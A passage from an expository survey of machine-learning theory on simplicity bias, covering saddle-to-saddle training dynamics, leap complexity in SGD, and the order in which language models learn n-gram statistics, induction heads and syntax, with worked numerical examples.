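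Frequency can also change while the order of the statistics stays fixed. Suppose every pixel is either +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether two pixels agree in one task and on the product of three pixels in another. If the values in the two-pixel task shrink to +0.1 and −0.1, its classes still differ in their covariance, but the output has to change from one label to the other over a tenth of the distance. The two-pixel task is then simpler than the three-pixel task by order of statistics but more complex by frequency.

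## Why complexity rises in steps: escaping one saddle point after another

A network in the lazy regime reduces every pattern of error from the first step, though at different speeds, so its loss falls smoothly. But when a network starts from small weights, its loss often stays almost flat for a long time, drops sharply, and flattens out again. After each drop, the network computes a more complex function. The usual explanation, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, is that training stays near one saddle point of the loss for a long time, escapes, and moves to the next, with the function becoming more complex at each escape. In most of this work, a function counts as simple if a network with few hidden units could compute it.

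### What a saddle point is

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinear step. It multiplies the input by a weight $u$ and then by a weight $v$, so its output is $uvx$. If the target is $y = x$ and the average of $x^2$ is 1, half the mean squared error is

$$L = \tfrac12(1-uv)^2$$

The slope of the loss is $-v(1-uv)$ with respect to $u$ and $-u(1-uv)$ with respect to $v$. Both slopes are zero at $u = v = 0$, so gradient descent would never leave that point if it started exactly there. This is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving both weights to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.28, while moving one to 0.5 and the other to −0.5 raises it to 0.78.

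Training is slow near the saddle because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both weights start at 0.01, both gradients are small and the weights grow slowly. As the weights grow, the gradients grow too, so the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau.

Larger networks without bias terms also have a stationary point where all weights are zero, provided that their units output zero for a zero input. The gradient for each layer's weights contains the other layers' weights as factors, so it is zero when all the weights are zero. A network with small random initial weights therefore starts near a saddle point.

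### A linear network that learns one mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published the standard example in 2014, a two-layer linear network $f(x) = W_2W_1x$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the layers' weight matrices. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) recounts how such a network splits the relation between inputs and outputs into parts and learns them in sequence.

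Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean zero and variance 1. The network then only has to learn the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs. Like any matrix, it is a sum of singular modes, each of which links one input direction to one output direction with some strength $s$. For example, if the targets are $y_1 = 4x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$, there are two modes, with strengths 4 and 1.

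Suppose also that the initial weights line up with the modes and are balanced, so that each mode has the same weight in both layers. The modes then train independently. Let $u$ and $v$ be a mode's weights in the two layers, and let $a = uv$ be the strength that the network has learned so far. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = v(s-uv), \qquad \tau\frac{dv}{dt} = u(s-uv)$$

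where $\tau$ sets the unit of time and shrinks as the learning rate grows. Because $u = v$, the learned strength obeys

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = (u^2+v^2)(s-a) = 2a(s-a)$$

This is the equation for a population that grows exponentially until it nears a limit. If $a$ starts at $a_0$, the solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

A mode reaches half its final strength at

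$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, the mode of strength 4 reaches half its final strength at about $1.04\tau$, when the mode of strength 1 has reached less than 1 per cent of its own. The weak mode is half learned at about $3.45\tau$. The loss starts at 8.5, drops to just under 0.5 as the network learns the strong mode, and approaches zero only when it has learned the weak one too. Between the two drops, the network outputs roughly $(4x_1, 0)$.

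The rank of a matrix is the number of modes it contains, so the rank of the learned solution rises from 0 to 1 to 2. Nakkiran and colleagues measure complexity by agreement with a linear classifier. This network would never become more complex by that measure, because its function is linear throughout training.

Smaller initial weights separate the steps further, as the formula for $t_{1/2}$ shows.

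| Initial strength $a_0$ | Half-time, mode of strength 4 | Half-time, mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.46\tau$ | $1.10\tau$ |
| 0.001 | $1.04\tau$ | $3.45\tau$ |
| 0.000001 | $1.90\tau$ | $6.91\tau$ |

The steps come from multiplying two layers together. A single-layer linear network can compute the same functions, but on these data its modes obey $\tau\,da/dt = s - a$, so every mode that starts near zero reaches half its strength at about $0.69\tau$, whether strong or weak.

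The initial weights needn't line up with the modes. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, proved that small random weights line up on their own. Near zero, the part of the weights along a mode of strength $s_k$ grows like $e^{s_kt}$. By the time the strongest mode, with strength $s_1$, has grown from a small size $\varepsilon$ to about 1, the others have only reached about

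$$\varepsilon^{\,1-s_k/s_1}$$

For strengths 4 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 0.0056. The weights are then almost entirely in the strongest mode, so the network is close to rank one.

### Small solutions inside large networks

Rank measures complexity in linear networks. For other architectures, Zhang and colleagues count the units the architecture needs to express a function. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small set of weights that the network slides across an image) or an attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in a sequence). ReLU units replace negative values with zero, so each one can add a kink to the function.

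| Architecture | What increases during training |
|---|---|
| Linear network | Rank |
| ReLU network | Number of kinks |
| Convolutional network | Number of kernels in effective use |
| Self-attention model | Number of attention heads in effective use |

The account rests on two theorems that apply to networks of any depth. One is that every stationary point of a small network also exists in any wider network of the same architecture. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best fit, with an outgoing weight of 6. If we replace that unit with two copies whose outgoing weights are 2 and 4, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. We can also widen the network by adding a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. This unit contributes nothing to the output, and its gradient is zero because the gradient for either set of weights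 is zero when the other set is zero.

A network with one unit usually can't fit the data exactly, so its best fit still has errors. A wider network could do better, and under mild conditions the stationary point where it computes that same fit is generally a saddle. A large network therefore has saddles where it computes a smaller network's best fit.

The other theorem concerns the paths between saddles. If two hidden units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. A unit with zero weights stays at zero. In a ReLU network, if one unit's weights are a positive multiple of another's, they remain so. While any of these conditions holds exactly, the network behaves like a narrower one.

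These theorems show that there are routes from each saddle to one with an extra effective unit, but not that training takes them. For training to take such a route, one unit or direction has to outgrow the others as the network leaves a saddle, so that the network keeps behaving almost like one with a single extra unit. It then approaches the best fit for that number of units. If errors remain, this fit is usually another saddle, and the process repeats. Zhang and colleagues give heuristic arguments that training behaves this way, but work them out in detail only for certain two-layer networks.

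The student network that Saad and Solla analysed in 1995 behaved similarly, with its three hidden units acting as one throughout a plateau. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) reports that later geometric work traced families of plateaus to such redundant hidden units.

### Plateaus caused by the data or by the initial weights

In a linear network, the data determine what grows first. All the units turn towards the strongest mode, because the weights along it grow fastest. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, the starting weights matter more. Each head multiplies two sets of its own weights together, so its weights grow faster as they get larger, and the head that happens to start largest outgrows the others.

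The equation $dv/dt = v^2$ is a minimal example of this acceleration. Suppose two weights follow it, starting at 0.010 and 0.005. When the larger one reaches 1, the smaller one is only 0.0099. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the smaller one would have reached 0.5.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
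|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| All modes in the data equally strong | No plateau after the first | Shorter plateaus, but still several |
| Larger random initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

Adding attention heads shortens the plateaus because the largest starting values among many random draws lie closer together. When all modes are equally strong, a linear network jumps from rank zero to full rank, skipping the intermediate levels of complexity. So even with tiny initial weights, whether complexity rises in steps can depend on the data alone.

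Plateaus don't require a start near a saddle either. In one simulation, the initial weights of a linear network were large but close to low rank. The loss fell quickly at first, and the plateaus came later. If the initial weights already have about the right rank, the loss can fall exponentially fast while the network learns a low-rank solution. This weakens the common rule of thumb that a fast exponential fall in the loss is a sign of lazy training.

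Some networks don't fit this account. Units with the activation function tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve through zero, are nearly linear for small inputs, so a two-layer tanh network also starts by developing weights of rank one. But tanh flattens out for larger inputs, and weights that are proportional across units don't stay that way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. There are also no intermediate solutions if a single unit can express every function the whole network can, as in a linear network with one output.

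### Predicting when each unit activates

Kunin and colleagues developed a procedure, based on the sequence of saddles, for predicting the order, time and size of each drop in the loss. All the units in a two-layer network start dormant, with weights so small that they hardly affect the output. A dormant unit's utility is the average product of its output and the network's current error. While the unit's weights are tiny, its weight vector turns towards directions of higher utility much faster than it grows.

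The first unit whose weights reach a length of 1 becomes active. The active units then minimise the loss together. This changes the remaining error, which changes the utility of every dormant unit, and the cycle starts again.

In a diagonal linear network, each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, whose product is that coordinate's coefficient. For these networks, Kunin and colleagues proved that the procedure gives the true sequence of saddles and times as the initial weights shrink to zero. The network activates coordinates one at a time, but it can also drop one, because a coefficient has to pass through zero to change sign, so the number of active coordinates doesn't always rise. For fully connected linear networks, their formulas for the sequence are a conjecture that agrees well with simulations.

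They also analysed a nonlinear network, with squaring units, that learns to add numbers modulo $p$, as on a clock face. The network receives each number as a shifted copy of a fixed template, which is a sum of waves. It learns these waves from largest amplitude to smallest. The analysis assumes for simplicity that a group of units activates at once for each wave, but a simulation with $p = 20$ and 18 units closely matched the prediction.

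The template in that simulation contained waves of frequency 1, 3 and 5, with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. Amplitude and frequency put these waves in the same order, so the simulation can't show which one matters. The analysis shows that amplitude does, so the network would learn the frequency-5 wave first if it were the strongest. In Rahaman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, networks fitted low-frequency waves first even when the high-frequency ones were stronger. The tasks differ, since the waves here are part of how the numbers are encoded, while theirs describe how the output changes with the input. But the two results show that an order based on units or amplitudes needn't match one based on frequency.

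### Staircases and leaps

The length of a plateau also depends on how much the network has to find before it can make further progress. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures this with a quantity called leap complexity. The inputs are the same as in the parity task, $d$ random values of +1 or −1, but the target can be any function of a few of them, called $z_1, z_2$ and so on, at unknown positions. Any such target is a weighted sum of products of these few values, plus perhaps a constant.

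To find the leap, put the products in some order and count how many new values each one introduces. The largest count is the score for that order, and the leap is the lowest score that any order achieves. Two targets show the difference:

$$h_1 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4, \qquad h_2 = z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

The first is a staircase in which each product adds one new value, so its leap is 1. The second is an isolated parity, which introduces all four values at once, so its leap is 4.

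Near the start of training, a product of $k$ values pushes each of a unit's relevant weights with a force proportional to the product of its other $k-1$ relevant weights. Random initial weights have a size of about $1/\sqrt d$, so the force is about

$$d^{-(k-1)/2}$$

With $d = 100$, this is 1 for a single value and 0.001 for a product of four. In the staircase, the term $z_1$ quickly makes the weight on $z_1$ large. The term $z_1z_2$ can then push the weight on $z_2$ at full strength, and each later term can do the same for the next weight. The isolated parity has no lower-order terms, so SGD has to find all four positions together.

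Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the total time to learn the target, up to logarithmic factors, is

$$\tilde\Theta\big(d^{\max(\text{Leap},\,2)}\big)$$

This includes the work in each step, which is proportional to $d$. The number of SGD steps is about $d^{\max(\text{Leap}-1,\,1)}$. The table compares this with kernel methods, which learn with fixed features, as networks do in the lazy regime.

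| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Total time for SGD | Examples or features a kernel method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1 | $d$ | $d^2$ | at least of order $d^4$ |
| $z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 2 | $d$ | $d^2$ | at least of order $d^4$ |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | $d^3$ | $d^4$ | at least of order $d^4$ |

Ignoring constants, when $d = 100$, $d$ steps is a hundred and $d^3$ steps is a million. Bardone and colleagues found the same $d^3$ scaling for a direction that only fourth-order statistics reveal. The staircase doesn't help kernel methods, because the number of samples they need depends on the largest product in the target. Adding $z_1z_2$ to the isolated parity makes the formula longer but the task much easier for SGD, so a target with a longer description can have lower leap complexity.

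In a simulation with $d = 100$, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers of a 300-unit network on a target whose four products introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new values. The test error fell in four stages, after roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps.

The conjecture is unproved, apart from earlier results for leap 1. It covers fully connected networks with rotationally symmetric random initial weights, and for each set of products it allows exceptions for a negligible share of the possible coefficients. The 2023 proof covers two-layer networks with inputs drawn from a bell curve, and targets in which each product contains the one before it and adds at least two to the degree. Unlike most work on saddles, it deals with SGD on one fresh example at a time, but in a modified form that trains one layer after the other, freezes the bias terms and limits the size of the weights. The proof shows that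 the network finds the relevant coordinates in about the conjectured number of steps. It shows that the network then fits the whole target only for an even narrower class of targets.

Abbe and colleagues also proved lower bounds for algorithms that can access only noisy averages of the label multiplied by some function of the input. On Boolean data, these algorithms need resources of order at least $d^{\text{Leap}}$. The bound supports the conjecture but doesn't settle it, because SGD uses individual examples and so falls outside this class.

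### Deeper nonlinear networks

Depth can make the first plateau much longer. In the one-unit example, each weight's slope near zero was proportional to one other weight. With three layers, it is proportional to the product of two others, which is only 0.0001 if both are 0.01.

Rawal and DeWeese calculated the length of the first plateau for deep networks with one output and smooth activation functions such as tanh. If the first $r$ layers start with weights of a small size $\varepsilon$ and the remaining layers start with weights of ordinary size, the escape time depends on $r$ as follows, apart from constant factors.

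| Layers that start small | Escape time | Value for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\Gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/\Gamma$ | 1 |
| 2 | $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\Gamma$ | 4.6 |
| 3 | $1/(\Gamma\varepsilon)$ | 100 |
| 4 | $1/(\Gamma\varepsilon^2)$ | 10,000 |

The total number of layers affects only the constants, so a deep network need not have a long plateau as long as few of its layers start with small weights.

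$\Gamma$ is the length of the vector $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, the average of the label times the input. With two equally common classes, this vector is the class-mean term that drives the first stage of learning in Refinetti and colleagues' single neuron. Near the saddle, smooth units behave almost linearly, so the network first learns a linear function along this direction. The result therefore connects small initial weights with both the linear first phase and the early use of class means. It holds only when $\Gamma$ is above zero, which rules out parities of two or more values.

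Rawal and DeWeese also found that a network can begin learning several features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle. With a single output, the network initially responds only to their combined effect in the direction $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, and its overlaps with the features grow in fixed proportions, so one drop in the loss can correspond to several features.

ReLU units have a kink at zero, so this calculation doesn't cover them. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the directions in which the weights of a deep ReLU network can grow straight out from zero. In the fastest of these directions, the later layers are close to rank one. Beyond some initial layers, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ exceeds every other by a factor of at least order $\ell^{1/4}$. The ReLU also has less effect in deeper layers, so the later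 layers are nearly linear.

The guarantee is weak at realistic depths, since $\ell^{1/4}$ is only 2 at the sixteenth layer, but experiments gave a clearer result. When Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small weights, its loss had two distinct plateaus. After the first escape, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second one appeared towards the end of training.

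The early layers can have a higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues constructed an example with eight points evenly spaced around a circle and targets that alternate between +1 and −1. For a three-layer network, the fastest escape with rank one in every layer has a speed of about 0.414, while one with rank two in the first layer reaches 0.5. In simulations of this first escape, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

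They conjecture that later escapes gradually raise the bottleneck rank, which is the smallest $k$ for which a function can be written as $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ outputs $k$ numbers. A zigzag that depends on one input coordinate has bottleneck rank one, however many kinks it has. So even for ReLU networks, two accounts of saddle-to-saddle dynamics can differ on which of two functions is simpler.

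The proof of Bantzis and colleagues ends with the first escape. Kumar and Haupt go a little further in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025). They consider homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. ReLU networks without biases are an example. At the saddles they study, some hidden units are in use and the others have zero incoming and outgoing weights.

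Kumar and Haupt proved that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time. During this time the small weights remain small but settle into a direction. In experiments, the network then escaped and approached another saddle. Units that had dropped to zero before the escape stayed at zero until the network arrived there. Kumar and Haupt could not prove this last part.

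They also built a training method, neuron pursuit, on the same idea. It starts with one unit in each layer and trains the network to a minimum, then adds a unit with carefully chosen weights, trains the enlarged network, and repeats. Their experiments show that networks grown this way can learn, but they don't show that large networks follow the same path in ordinary training.

### When the steps overlap or disappear

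Kumar and Haupt call saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run an open problem, especially in deeper networks. Most of the proofs require small initial weights, simple data and very small steps on the average loss rather than the random batches of SGD. Large random initial weights lead towards lazy training instead. An optimiser such as Adam can take sizeable steps even where gradients are tiny, so it may pass a saddle with little or no plateau.

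Even when a network learns in sequence, its loss curve may look smooth. In the linear example with $a_0 = 0.001$, the modes of strength 4 and 1 produced two clear drops. Suppose the data also contain modes of strength 3 and 2.

| Strength of mode | Reaches 10 per cent | Reaches 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.76\tau$ | $1.31\tau$ |
| 3 | $0.97\tau$ | $1.70\tau$ |
| 2 | $1.35\tau$ | $2.45\tau$ |
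| 1 | $2.35\tau$ | $4.55\tau$ |

Each mode now starts to grow before the previous one has finished, so the later plateaus vanish, but the network still learns the modes in the same order. Something similar happened when Abbe and colleagues trained a network on a three-step staircase with $d = 50$. The network learned all three relevant coordinates within 5,000 steps, without visible saddles.

Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that loss curves in practice don't always show visible steps, so their procedure may apply only in some regimes. They also point to work suggesting that scaling laws, the regular curves that describe how the loss of large models falls as the models and their training grow, may be the sum of many small transitions. But lazy training also produces smooth curves, without any saddles, so we can't tell from a smooth loss curve alone whether training went through many overlapping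 steps or none. Telling these cases apart requires measurements inside the network during training, such as the singular values that Bantzis and colleagues tracked on MNIST.

A visible plateau also doesn't yet prove that the network is computing a function that a smaller network could express. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the stationary points they found are the only ones, and they note that particular datasets might create others.

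## The order of learning in language models

Language models are networks trained to predict text. Their loss falls smoothly for most of training, so it is hard to tell from the loss curve alone when they learn different things. Researchers therefore save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and compare each checkpoint's predictions with those of much simpler models of text. In most of these comparisons, complexity means the order of the statistics a model uses, as it did for images, but here the statistics describe how often words occur together.

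### N-grams as moments

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, a task called next-token prediction. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that follows, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits.

The simplest language model ignores the preceding text and always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. These frequencies, called unigram statistics, are the best constant prediction. A bigram model also uses the current token, so it gives "York" a high probability after "New". An n-gram model uses the last $n-1$ tokens.

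Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are moments, so the ordering they had tested on images has an exact counterpart in text. Take a vocabulary of two words, "apple" and "pear", and sequences of three words. Write "apple" as (1, 0) and "pear" as (0, 1), which is called one-hot encoding. The sequence "apple apple pear" becomes

$$(1,0,\;1,0,\;0,1)$$

The second entry is 1 only if the first word is "pear", and the fifth is 1 only if the third word is "apple". The average of the second entry over many sequences is therefore the probability that the first word is "pear". The average product of the two entries is a second-order moment:

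$$\mathbb{E}[x_2x_5] = P(\text{first word is pear and third word is apple})$$

The same holds for any product of entries, because a product of zeros and ones is 1 only if all of its factors are 1. Squaring an entry does not change it. The moments are therefore exactly the probabilities of finding certain words at certain positions.

Networks first multiply each word's code of zeros and ones by a matrix, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Belrose and colleagues showed that if two collections of text have the same n-gram statistics up to order $k$, their embeddings also have the same moments up to order $k$.

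In the theorem, n-grams can consist of non-adjacent words, such as the first and third, but the experiments cover only runs of adjacent tokens because including gaps would have taken too much memory. The theorem doesn't predict which moments a network will learn first.

### Pythia on text with no grammar

Belrose and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, Pythia's training text, and used the counts to generate new sequences of 2,049 tokens. In unigram text, each token appears about as often as in real text, but the order is random. In bigram text, each token plausibly follows the one before, but longer stretches make no sense. The team also generated 3-gram and 4-gram text from a subset of the Pile.

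The entropy of each kind of text sets a floor for the average loss, which even a perfect predictor of that text couldn't beat.

| Text | Entropy, bits per byte | Loss of Pythia during training |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 2.89 | Falls, rises, falls again |
| Bigram | 2.04 | Falls, rises, falls again |
| 3-gram | not given | Falls, levels off, falls again |
| 4-gram | not given | Falls without rising |

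On unigram and bigram text, the loss reaches a low point between about steps 64 and 256, rises until about step 1,000, and then falls again. The low point comes earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. The curves hardly change with different random starts.

The early fall and rise match what the same team saw with images. A model that has learned only token frequencies predicts jumbled text well. Once it also uses context, it gives high probabilities to tokens that would fit real text, and those tokens rarely come next in jumbled text.

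The second fall has no counterpart in the image experiments. Belrose and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, in which the model uses earlier tokens in a sequence to improve its predictions of later ones. For example, after several hundred tokens of jumbled text, a model could stop relying on word order. If this is the cause, the loss should be lower near the end of a sequence than near the beginning.

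They tested this at six checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model. Early in training, the loss was about the same at every position. Later in training, it rose over the opening tokens and then declined along the rest of the sequence. The initial rise is presumably because the start of a jumble looks like ordinary text, so the model can't yet detect that ordinary rules don't apply.

Belrose and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and the timing matches only loosely. The average loss on bigram text starts falling again after about 1,000 training steps, but the decline in loss from earlier to later tokens within a bigram sequence appears only after step 8,000. The timing matches better for unigram text, where some decline within the sequence appears by step 1,000. Establishing the cause would require blocking in-context learning and checking whether the second fall in average loss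 disappears.

### The same sequence in other architectures

Pythia models are transformers, which are built around attention. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) asked whether the order of learning depends on that design. They trained 18 models with 130 to 169 million parameters: six transformers, six RWKV models, which are recurrent networks, and six Mamba models, which are state-space models. All three architectures received the same text in the same order. Including Pythia and some copies of GPT-2, an older language model, the study covers 1,418 checkpoints.

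For each checkpoint, they compared the model's probabilities for about 78,000 words in real sentences with those from n-gram models. In every architecture, the correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, even between architectures.

Michaelov and colleagues also modelled each checkpoint's predictions using three quantities: unigram probability, 5-gram probability, and how similar a word's meaning is to that of its context. When the influence of unigrams peaked, the three together accounted for 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in predictions, depending on the model. That share then fell, but never below half. Even late in training, the models gave common words higher probabilities than the 5-gram statistics warranted.

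On ordinary text, larger models moved further from unigram and bigram predictions than smaller ones did. This seems to conflict with Belrose and colleagues' suggestion that larger models retain early n-gram knowledge better. They based it on small models, whose loss on n-gram text tended to rise again late in training. Both could be true, because a large model may still be able to make bigram predictions where they work, such as on bigram text, after it has stopped making them on ordinary sentences. Correlations between outputs can't settle this, since they don't show which computations a model has kept.

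### A bigram model inside the language model

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models for a small set of weights that makes bigram predictions when all the others, apart from the embeddings and some scaling weights, are set to zero. The search learns which weights to keep without changing their values.

They found such subnetworks in every model they tried, up to a billion parameters. The table shows how closely predictions correlate with those of a bigram model, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

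| Model | Full model | Best bigram subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 |

About 10 million weights were enough to get close to the best match, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with only 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.959. Most of the subnetwork is in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each position separately, and the largest share is in the first layer. This makes sense for a rule that needs only the current token.

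A search over a billion weights might find a set that imitates bigrams by accident. Chang and Bergen found weaker bigram subnetworks even in models with random weights, so they also removed the subnetwork from the finished model. The loss rose drastically, and the model produced text that repeated a single common token. Removing a random set of weights with the same size and distribution across layers had almost no effect.

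This is the best evidence for retention in language models. It is more direct than Nakkiran and colleagues' evidence from image networks because it identifies weights that the finished model depends on.

In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork matches a bigram model best around step 4,000, over 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions are closest to bigrams. The model therefore keeps improving its bigram knowledge after its predictions have begun to move away from bigrams. Later, this knowledge becomes more spread out across the weights. With 500,000 weights, the best correlation falls from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses these weights for subtler predictions.

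### Interactions among more than two words

N-grams of adjacent words miss much of what makes text predictable, since a verb may depend on a subject ten words earlier. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) measures complexity by how many tokens interact at once, wherever they are in the sequence. An interaction of order three is a dependence among three tokens that no combination of pairwise dependences can reproduce.

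Counting every such interaction in a large vocabulary is impossible, so the team built a model whose design limits the order of the interactions it can learn. The model uses factored attention, in which how much one position draws on another depends only on the positions, and not on the words there as in ordinary attention. It squares its values between layers. Its task is masked language modelling, which means predicting a hidden word from the words around it.

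With one layer, the prediction scores are a weighted sum over the surrounding words, so only pairs matter. Each further layer squares the result and so doubles the number of surrounding words that can be multiplied together. Adding the hidden word itself, $n$ layers can capture interactions up to order

$$2^{n-1}+1$$

Two, four and six layers therefore reach orders 3, 9 and 33. Rende and colleagues trained such models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They used each model to turn real stories into "clones" with limited interactions by repeatedly hiding a word and drawing a replacement. The order-3 clone contains passages like "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". An unrestricted BERT-style model, a standard type of masked language model, produced "Max was a small puppy who was buzzing in a basket".

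They then trained a separate four-layer BERT-style model on the real stories and tested it on the clones.

| Clone | Highest order | Loss from step 10,000 to 30,000 | Loss from step 30,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 3 | Little change | Little change |
| Four layers | 9 | Falls | Little change |
| Six layers | 33 | Falls | Falls |
| BERT-style | Not limited | Falls | Falls |

Until about step 6,000, the model did equally well on all the clones, so it wasn't yet using the differences between them. A two-layer model trained on next-token prediction gave a similar result. Its loss on the low-order clones stopped improving within 500 steps, while its loss on the others kept falling.

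The main weakness is that each clone is made by rewriting real stories, and Rende and colleagues concede that some unintended correlations may survive. Any leftover high-order patterns would make the clones more alike, which would probably hide differences in timing rather than create them.

In a more controlled test, they generated sequences of 20 tokens from a distribution whose only built-in interactions are among four tokens, and trained a three-layer factored model on them by SGD. The loss levelled off first at the lowest value possible with interactions between pairs of tokens, then at the lowest value possible with interactions among up to three, before the model captured the full pattern. These plateaus resemble those in saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

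A simplified two-layer version shows where the first plateau comes from. If each token is a single number $x_j$, the prediction is

$$\sum_j a_jx_j + \sum_j a_j\Big(\sum_k b_{jk}x_k\Big)^2$$

where the $b$ weights belong to the first layer and the $a$ weights to the last. The slope of the loss with respect to each $b$ weight contains other $b$ weights as a factor, so it is zero when they are all zero. The slope for the $a$ weights isn't. If training starts near zero, the last layer therefore learns the pairwise part while the first layer hardly moves. Whether the first layer then starts to grow depends on the three-way correlations in the data. In the three-layer experiment, too, the last layer moved first and the first layer last.

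### Induction heads and syntax

Some abilities appear so suddenly that researchers can tell when in training they emerged. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Lovelace". This is like a bigram rule, except that the statistics come from the current text instead of the training data.

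As *Position* recounts, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that early in training, induction heads form abruptly at the same time as in-context learning improves. Other studies, which Michaelov and colleagues review, found that these heads appear only after a model has learned to predict n-grams from its training data. The link with in-context learning may weaken later, since models seem to rely less on induction heads for tasks they have memorised in their weights.

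The evidence on grammar is stronger because it includes interventions during training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT and tracked whether its attention heads focused on grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". They also tested whether the model preferred grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones.

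The loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Grammatical attention appeared abruptly at the start of the drop, and scores on the grammar test began to climb soon afterwards. To test whether the higher scores required grammatical attention, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for attending to grammatically related words. Models trained with this penalty never developed the more complex grammatical abilities.

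Blocking the attention pattern also made a different improvement happen earlier, at about step 6,000, which suggests that the two ways of predicting words compete. Penalising grammatical attention for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Rewarding it throughout training improved the model early on but made it worse later. The strategy that a network adopts first can therefore interfere with others.

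Chen and colleagues treat grammatical attention as a case of simplicity bias, in the sense of learning simple functions first, but their measurements only partly support this. They estimated complexity by intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies. By this measure, the model got simpler for most of training, including just before grammatical attention appeared. It got more complex only between that point and the improvement on the grammar test. The n-gram results show growth in the range of statistics a model can use, which can happen while intrinsic dimension shrinks.

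### Breakthroughs that the average hides

BERT's steep drop is visible because it affects many words at once. A sudden change that affects only a few examples barely changes the average loss. Suppose a dataset has 100 groups of examples, and the loss on each group falls from 1 to 0 within 100 steps. If the model learns the groups one after another, the average loss falls in a straight line over 10,000 steps, even though the loss on each group drops suddenly.

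*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) develops a way to recover such groups without knowing them in advance. A single example may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times, so its loss curve, too, can hide separate changes. This limits the obvious approach of clustering examples whose losses fall at the same time.

Their method, POLCA, therefore splits each example's loss by direction in weight space as well. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, the change in loss at step $t$ is approximately

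$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;w_t)\rangle\;\langle b, w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights along $b$. If the slope is −2 and the weights moved by 0.1, the loss on that example changed by about −0.2 because of that direction. The method uses directions in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints, and discards those along which the average loss doesn't fall overall.

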